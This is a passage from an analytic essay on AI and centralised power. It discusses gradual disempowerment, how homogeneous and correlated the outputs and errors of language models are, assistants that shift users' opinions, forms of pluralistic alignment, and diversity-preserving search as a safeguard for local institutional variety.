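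*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those its makers intended. This is little comfort here, since a singleton may itself be an extreme concentration of power. The essay also argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good. An aligned AI might treat a province better than any human minister would, but the province could do little if it stopped doing so.

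A state that keeps human soldiers and officials may fall behind competitors that automate. A singleton has no rivals, so it could keep humans in these roles without that risk. But it would be choosing to depend on people who might disobey it, and it could later change its mind.

Units might also gain new things to withhold from the centre, such as computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. They have separate countries in mind, but a federation could do the same among its provinces. A province that hosted a tenth of the centre's computing power, and could switch it off, would regain some leverage. However, most units would host nothing so important, and the centre might seize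 the facility before the province could switch it off.

### How alike the answers are

Even units with real autonomy would learn less from one another if they all took the same advice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, tested more than 70 language models on requests that have no single correct answer. When 25 of the models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to either a river or a weaver. Across a larger set of requests, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content.

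Shared mistakes would do more harm in government than shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers and the errors were unrelated, the figure would be 33 per cent. The larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them, which makes it less likely that better models will catch one another's mistakes.

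Some evidence suggests that these models also influence the people who use them. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural subjects, some of them with AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which people wrote about public issues with an assistant that favoured one side. Participants' own opinions moved towards the assistant's, and warning them about its bias did not prevent this. Because the researchers chose the bias, the experiments show that an assistant can shift opinion, but not that ordinary assistants are narrowing it across a society. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these studies.

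### Many viewpoints from one system

Some researchers want to train models to represent a wider range of views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three forms of "pluralistic alignment". Suppose 60 per cent of a population would allow assisted dying, nearly everyone else would forbid it, and one person in a thousand holds a third view that others find absurd.

| Form | What the model does | Its answer on assisted dying | The rare view |
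|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains the cases for and against | Left out, unless somebody classes it as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a chosen perspective | Argues as a Catholic or a libertarian on request | Appears if a user asks for it and the developer permits it |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Says yes in 60 answers out of 100 | Appears in one answer out of 1,000 |

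The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They also allow further restrictions from above, for instance for safety. An Overton model in 1730 would probably have left out Benjamin Lay's opposition to slavery. The other two forms also need somebody to decide which perspectives a model may adopt or which population it should match. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that the standard methods of training models on human preferences made the models' answers less representative of the spread of opinion, though this evidence, from their own tests and other work, all comes from models that are now old.

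A model that could argue for every view would still not supply independent judgement. If eleven advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and judge independently, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If all eleven are voices of one system that has already reached a conclusion, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, however different they sound. Such a system can still produce arguments its users had not considered, as an AI devil's advocate does. But agreement among its voices adds no evidence, and whoever controls the system can change all of them with a single update.

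*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that technical design alone cannot solve alignment. People have conflicting interests, so institutions must keep deciding whom a system should serve, what trade-offs to accept, and how those affected can contest the decision. A province would therefore gain more from a model it could choose, inspect and replace than from a central model that politely represented its views. But if the findings on shared errors hold for newer models, even separately owned ones would make many of the same errors.

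### What a machine singleton might do better

The evolutionary algorithms that Bostrom mentioned as a source of internal diversity generate many candidate solutions, test them, and make new ones by varying those that do well. Simple versions tend to produce near-copies of one winner, but others keep the best candidate in each of many categories. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) used this method to give a six-legged robot thousands of different ways of walking. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried a few of these gaits and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. A centre could likewise preserve institutions that perform slightly worse today in case conditions change.

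Like Muir's breeding of hens, this kind of search cannot show that its designers chose the wrong goal. For example, Bostrom's singleton might discover many ways to run a court without learning that it was wrong about the purpose of courts.

AI could also give a centre better information about the results of local policies. A system that read every county's accounts might have detected that land windfalls were making some of China's pilots look successful. It could also compare thousands of local policies, more than any ministry has time to read. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI tools will improve collective decision-making more generally. These gains are plausible, but nobody has measured them across a whole government. Better information might also tempt a centre to withdraw local freedom, as Beijing did once it could govern more closely.

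Experiments on living people would remain slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human thinking and institutional schedules would speed up much less. A charter city may need twenty years before anyone can judge it fairly. At that pace, the world would go through two centuries of technological change in that time, and the results might be obsolete. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that societies will not, by default, have time for slow trial and error, so people should start designing new institutions before the acceleration begins. A singleton would have no rivals to race against, so it could also slow the technology down until its experiments had finished.
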